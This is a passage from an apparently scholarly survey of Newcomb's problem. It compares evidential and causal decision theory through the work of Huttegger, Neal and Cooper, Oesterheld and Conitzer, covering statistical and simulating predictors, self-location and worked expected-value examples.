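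Huttegger changes a different assumption. In Skyrms's model, the gap between a and b closes only when the chooser is nearly certain what she will do, whereas in Huttegger's, a and b move towards each other throughout deliberation, as she learns more about her own inclinations, and stay equal once they meet. In the simplest version, a and b always add up to 1. If b starts at 0.01, she leans towards taking one box at first. But b keeps rising, and when it passes 0.4995, the gap falls below 0.001 and two-boxing becomes the better act. She then starts to lean towards two-boxing, and ends up certain that she will take both boxes. Huttegger shows that the same thing happens in a more general version, where a and b can vary separately.

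The two models differ on what happens when the acts have equal value. Skyrms's chooser stops thinking at that point, although her act is still correlated with the prediction. Huttegger argues that she has no reason to stop while there may be more to learn, and that even a slight further weakening of the correlation would start to move her towards taking both boxes.

This reconciles EDT with CDT only if reflection can uncover nearly everything that connects the act with the prediction. Huttegger accepts that it sometimes can't. A chooser may believe that the predictor knows something about how she makes decisions that she can't discover by examining herself. He says that such a person doesn't regard herself as acting with *integrity*, by which he means choosing based only on her beliefs, desires and the decision rule she thinks correct. She thinks hidden factors also influence what she does,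 so she doubts that she is fully effective as an agent. In his view, the two theories conflict only for people like her.

With the usual prizes, even a very small doubt is enough for EDT to favour one box. If the gap settles at 0.002 instead of zero, EDT favours it by $1,000. Such a doubt is not unusual among people who face the standard version of Newcomb's problem. The chooser must have no private reason to think herself an exception, and Neal applies this rule even to what she knows about how her deliberations are going. Someone whose reflections had removed the correlation would fail this condition. Lewis drew a similar conclusion in 1981. He agreed that a fully rational person with complete self-knowledge could never face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also advise people who fall short of that. Huttegger replies that he is comparing the two theories at their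 best, and that CDT also makes heavy demands on people, since they must weigh every relevant causal relationship.

The conflict remains for the player Hoefer and colleagues describe. She doesn't know how her state of mind at the interview leads to her final choice, while the predictor, they say, "knows us better than we know ourselves". So EDT can still recommend that she take one box, and CDT recommends both. Huttegger adds that a causal decision theorist in her position also believes that something besides her own reasons helps determine what she does. She still takes both boxes, because she gives the million the same probability whichever act she considers.

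## When the prediction is made by simulating the chooser

A causal decision theorist is justified in giving the million the same probability for both acts only if her choice has no influence on the prediction. Whether it does depends on how the predictor works, which the usual story leaves out. Neal compares a predictor that relies on statistical patterns with one that runs a detailed simulation of the chooser's thoughts. He argues for taking both boxes in the statistical case and one box in the simulation case, and he thinks causal decision theory gives the right advice in each.

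### Predicting from statistics

A statistical predictor sorts people into groups by attributes such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have studied philosophy. Suppose that 80 per cent of people belong to a group in which 5 per cent would take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55 per cent would. If the predictor assumes that each person will do what most of their group would do, it correctly predicts about 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. If it instead predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and a random 14 per cent of the larger one, it correctly predicts about 77 per cent of each, far above the 50.05 per cent at which EDT and CDT start to disagree.

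To learn how each group behaves, the predictor has to deceive people, because they may not do what they say they would. It must convince a sample that they are playing a real game against a predictor with a proven record, perhaps by bribing others to pose as past players. If their choices don't allow the accuracy it advertised, it advertises a lower accuracy to new people, and repeats this until the advertised accuracy matches what their choices allow.

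The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky did something similar in 1992. As Neal recounts, they told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their answers to earlier questions, and 65 per cent took one box. The program didn't exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of one-boxers and 71 per cent of two-boxers. These figures probably overstate the accuracy a real program could achieve, because the researchers chose the rule using the same 40 people.

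The chooser must not know both which group she is in and how the predictor treats that group, or she could work out the forecast's probability, much as the philosophy student did. If the groups depend on brain volume or gene variants, she may not know which one she is in. Neal admits that people's private knowledge about themselves could undermine this condition in practice. He claims only that such a game is easy to imagine without any fantastic elements.

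He argues that some mixture of ordinary common causes must explain this predictor's success. If the chooser knew exactly which causes linked her choice to the forecast, he thinks she should clearly take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible set of causes, he concludes that she should also take both when she doesn't know which set is real. Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, replies that choosing with and without this knowledge are different problems. Her choice is evidence of what is in the box only until she learns the causes, so the rational act may change once she does. This reply is consistent, and nobody can refute it just by assuming that such evidence is irrelevant.

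### The impersonal version

To put pressure on Ahmed's position, Neal introduces an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It puts the million in every opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and in none of them otherwise. Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto, and a chooser knows that either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of them would take one box. She thinks the two figures equally likely and regards herself as typical. If she takes one box, the probability that most people would do the same is

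(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if she takes both boxes, the probability that most people would take both is 0.8. EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000, as it would with an ordinary predictor of that accuracy. CDT recommends taking both boxes.

The objection that two-boxers end up poorer than one-boxers doesn't apply in this game. Either everyone finds the million or nobody does, so the two-boxers of Toronto always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, even though they expected to be poor.

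A one-boxer could answer by comparing cities. If many cities played, and most people in half of them took one box, one-boxers would average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. But the gap would arise only because most one-boxers lived in the cities that got the million, and someone who changed her choice would still live in the same city.

A statistical predictor's forecast is about people in the chooser's group, and each group is like a city. The standard problem seems different because the forecast appears to be about her as an individual. In the example with two groups, everyone in the smaller group gets the million, so its one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and its two-boxers with $1,001,000. In the larger group, where about 14 per cent get the million, two-boxers again average $1,000 more. One-boxers do better overall only because more of them belong to the smaller group. This shows that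 one-boxers can be richer entirely because of the groups they belong to, but it doesn't prove that EDT is wrong.

Neal thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma resembles the impersonal problem more than the standard one. If two embezzlers know only that they are the same sort of person, one's decision is no better evidence of the other's than of any similar embezzler's. Under EDT, each should still cooperate for the usual prizes unless she already knows so much about such people that her own choice adds very little to her evidence. Neal calculates that she would need the equivalent of having watched about 1,000 such people, half of whom cooperated, before EDT favored defecting.

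### Why near-perfect accuracy may require a simulation

A chooser could base her decision on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name had an even number of letters. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, therefore calls predicting her "you-complete". He thinks a reliable predictor would need a simulation detailed enough to count as another copy of her. Neal likewise holds that predicting her choice with, say, 99.99 per cent accuracy requires simulating her thoughts and surroundings, because the choice may depend on whether a memory comes to mind or her pencil breaks.

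This claim is plausible for people, but it isn't proven. A predictor could be almost perfect at forecasting the choices of philosophers who had all published firm opinions on the problem, but they would know what it had forecast, so they wouldn't be facing Newcomb's problem. It is also logically possible that a single hidden trait settles nearly everyone's choice, although there is little reason to think that people have one.

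Nobody knows whether such a simulation is possible. Quantum physics rules out copying a person's exact physical state without disturbing it. Neal suspects that a less exact copy could still be conscious and very similar to the original, but would sometimes choose differently. An artificial intelligence on a digital computer would be much easier to predict, because the predictor could run a duplicate in the same artificial surroundings. Neal treats this case as a separate problem, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

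### What the simulated chooser can cause

Suppose the predictor scans the chooser, simulates her deliberation, and fills the opaque box according to what the simulated chooser does. Only then does the real chooser start to deliberate. Both of them seem to be sitting in front of two boxes, and neither can tell whether she is real. If she gives each possibility a probability of one half, CDT compares her acts as follows:

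| | She is real | She is the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What her choice determines | Which boxes the real chooser takes | Whether the predictor supplies the million |
| Effect of one-boxing instead of two-boxing | $1,000 less | $1,000,000 more |
| Effect multiplied by its probability | −$500 | +$500,000 |

One-boxing comes out $499,500 ahead under CDT's usual rule of holding fixed whatever the chooser can't affect. If she is the simulation, her choice comes before the forecast and causes it, so she can't treat the forecast as fixed.

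EDT also recommends taking one box, by a margin of $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. This is nearly twice CDT's margin when R is close to 1, because EDT also counts what her choice suggests about the other chooser. CDT counts only what she herself causes, so its margin doesn't depend on R.

Neal's argument assumes, among other things, that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious, as functionalists about the mind believe. If the simulation had no experiences, a chooser who knew she was conscious would know she was real, and Neal thinks she should then treat the predictor like a statistical one. The argument also assumes that nothing in her experience indicates whether she is real or simulated, so the simulation must include a convincing copy of the room.

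She must also care what the real chooser wins, even if she is the simulation and will cease to exist soon after deciding. If she doesn't, only the case in which she is real matters to her, and CDT recommends both boxes again. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and she can never be sure that she isn't the real one. Many people might still care more about their own future than about a duplicate's, and the usual story says only that the chooser wants money for herself. But the possible million still outweighs the possible loss of $1,000 as long as she values the real chooser's winnings at more than a thousandth of what she would value her own.

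Nor does the probability have to be one half. If she cares fully about the real chooser, and s is her probability of being the simulation, CDT recommends one box when

s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

that is, when s is above about 0.001. Neal assumes that she knows how the predictor works and doesn't consider someone who merely suspects a simulation. By this calculation, a small suspicion would be enough. If she gives a 1 per cent probability to the predictor's using a conscious simulation, and half of that to being the simulation herself, s is 0.005 and she should take one box. So a causal decision theorist who hears the usual story, with no account of the predictor's method, may have a reason to take one box after all.

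One could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the chooser can't be sure the predictor has already filled the box. Neal accepts this as a possible reading, but concludes that nobody could then face Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor. On either reading, he thinks the strong intuition in favour of taking one box when the predictor almost never errs is no evidence against CDT. Lewis suggested that an atom-for-atom replica would be a good way to predict his choice, and Neal finds it strange that Lewis didn't ask whether he might be the replica.

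### Several unreliable simulations

If one simulation is unreliable, the predictor could run three and go by the majority. Neal considers a case in which the real chooser and the three simulations each take one box with the same probability, p, and randomise independently. The probability that at least two simulations take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real chooser's expected winnings are q × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. These are highest when p is about 0.99983, which gives her roughly one chance in 6,000 of taking both boxes. On average she wins eight cents more than the million she would get by always taking one box. A single simulation that takes both boxes does no harm, because the other two outvote it, so she can occasionally afford to take the extra $1,000.

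She can reach the same figure while deliberating. She has a probability of ¼ of being real, in which case taking one box costs her $1,000. She has a probability of ¾ of being a simulation, but her choice then matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). She is indifferent between the boxes when

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 = ¼ × $1,000

and p ≈ 0.99983 is a solution. Neal takes the result to refute the idea that the real and simulated choosers are one person who must always choose alike.

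However, CDT doesn't guarantee this good result. Suppose she is certain that all the others will take both boxes. If she is a simulation, she can't change the majority alone, and if she is real, one-boxing costs her $1,000. By causal standards, she should therefore take both boxes. The same is true of the others, so the real chooser gets only $1,000.

### Whether self-location can always justify the best policy

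In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explore how far the simulation argument extends by asking whether CDT can always justify the policy that was best in advance, given suitable beliefs about which instance of herself an agent might be. They judge policies, including randomised ones, as EDT would, by their expected utility given that the agent follows them. In their sense, CDT justifies a policy if an agent who expects to follow it sees no act with better causal effects than the acts it prescribes.

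One of their examples has a predictor that is 75 per cent accurate. It tosses a coin, and on heads it fills the box at random, while on tails it simulates the agent. They use a rule called *generalised thirding*, which makes the probability of being in a given position proportional to the expected number of instances of the agent there. The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, about someone who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss. A real agent always exists and a simulated one exists half the time, so the agent has a probability of one third of being the simulation. CDT then favours one box by

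⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

Multiplying this by the expected number of instances, 1.5, gives $499,000. This equals the one-boxing policy's advantage in expected payoff when the policies are compared in advance ($750,000 against $251,000). The figures match because thirding weights each instance's causal effect by how likely that instance is to occur.

The general results depend on how smoothly the behaviour of a predictor, or of a similar agent, varies with the agent's own policy:

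| How the other's behaviour depends on the policy | What CDT can justify |
|---|---|
| A finite number of independent simulations would reproduce it exactly | Every policy that was best in advance |
| It varies continuously | Policies that come ever closer to a best one, as the model includes more simulations |
| It is differentiable | Every policy that was best in advance, even without an explicit simulation model |
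| It can jump | Sometimes not the best policy |

Cooper and colleagues propose "generalised generalised thirding" for the differentiable case. Roughly, the agent gives more credence to being a given part of the world the more strongly that part responds to small changes in her policy.

Even where these results apply, CDT can also justify bad policies. In a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Dorothea faces her twin Theodora, who wakes and decides twice without remembering the first time. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only she cooperates. Cooper and colleagues choose a dependence between the twins' choices that Dorothea can model by supposing that Theodora runs three simulations of her at each waking. Dorothea then has a six in seven chance of being a simulation. CDT permits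 her to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, 0.36 or zero. Judged in advance, the first is the best policy, with an expected payoff of about 2.19, but the second is the worst possible policy, at about 1.68.

Cooper and colleagues' main counterexample is a bottle of wine. A demon poisons the wine if it predicts any chance, however small, that the agent will drink. Drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1 to her, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. The best policy is never to drink, but if she expects to follow that policy, CDT tells her to drink. If she is the real agent, the wine is safe and she would gain by drinking. If she is a simulation used for the prediction, her act makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink whatever the demon does. They prove that no theory of self-location avoids this result if it gives some credence to being a real copy that exists,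 and none to situations that can't arise.

Another counterexample adapts the Adversarial Offer. The seller simulates the buyer once and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if it takes neither. Each box costs $1. If the real and simulated buyers can randomise independently, the best policy is to choose a box by a coin toss, which gains 50 cents on average, and CDT permits it. If their random choices always match, any box the real buyer takes will be empty, so the best policy is to buy nothing. CDT can't justify that policy, because an agent with any credence in being real will want to buy. If she is real, at least one box looks worth buying, as in the original offer. If she is the simulation and expects the real buyer to decline, nothing she does matters.

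### Predictors that do not simulate

Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction that matches her behaviour even if nobody simulated her. CDT could then recommend one box against a statistical predictor, although her choice would not cause the forecast. But it is hard to see why she should believe that she is the prediction. A forecast based on library records doesn't deliberate or experience anything, so someone who is deliberating has good reason to think she isn't one.

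Against a statistical predictor, the charge of contradiction still fails, and CDT's verdict may no longer change between planning and acting. If the predictor uses old bowling scores, committing to one box does not affect the prediction, so CDT recommends taking both boxes throughout. The verdict does change if the predictor uses something that a commitment would alter, such as the chooser's stated opinions or the state of her brain.

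The possibility of being a simulation helps much less against the charge that CDT loses money. Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller needs to predict a buyer only slightly better than chance, which ordinary statistics could achieve. The buyer would have no reason to think she was a simulation, and no option dominates the others, so Neal's defence of two-boxing doesn't cover her purchase.
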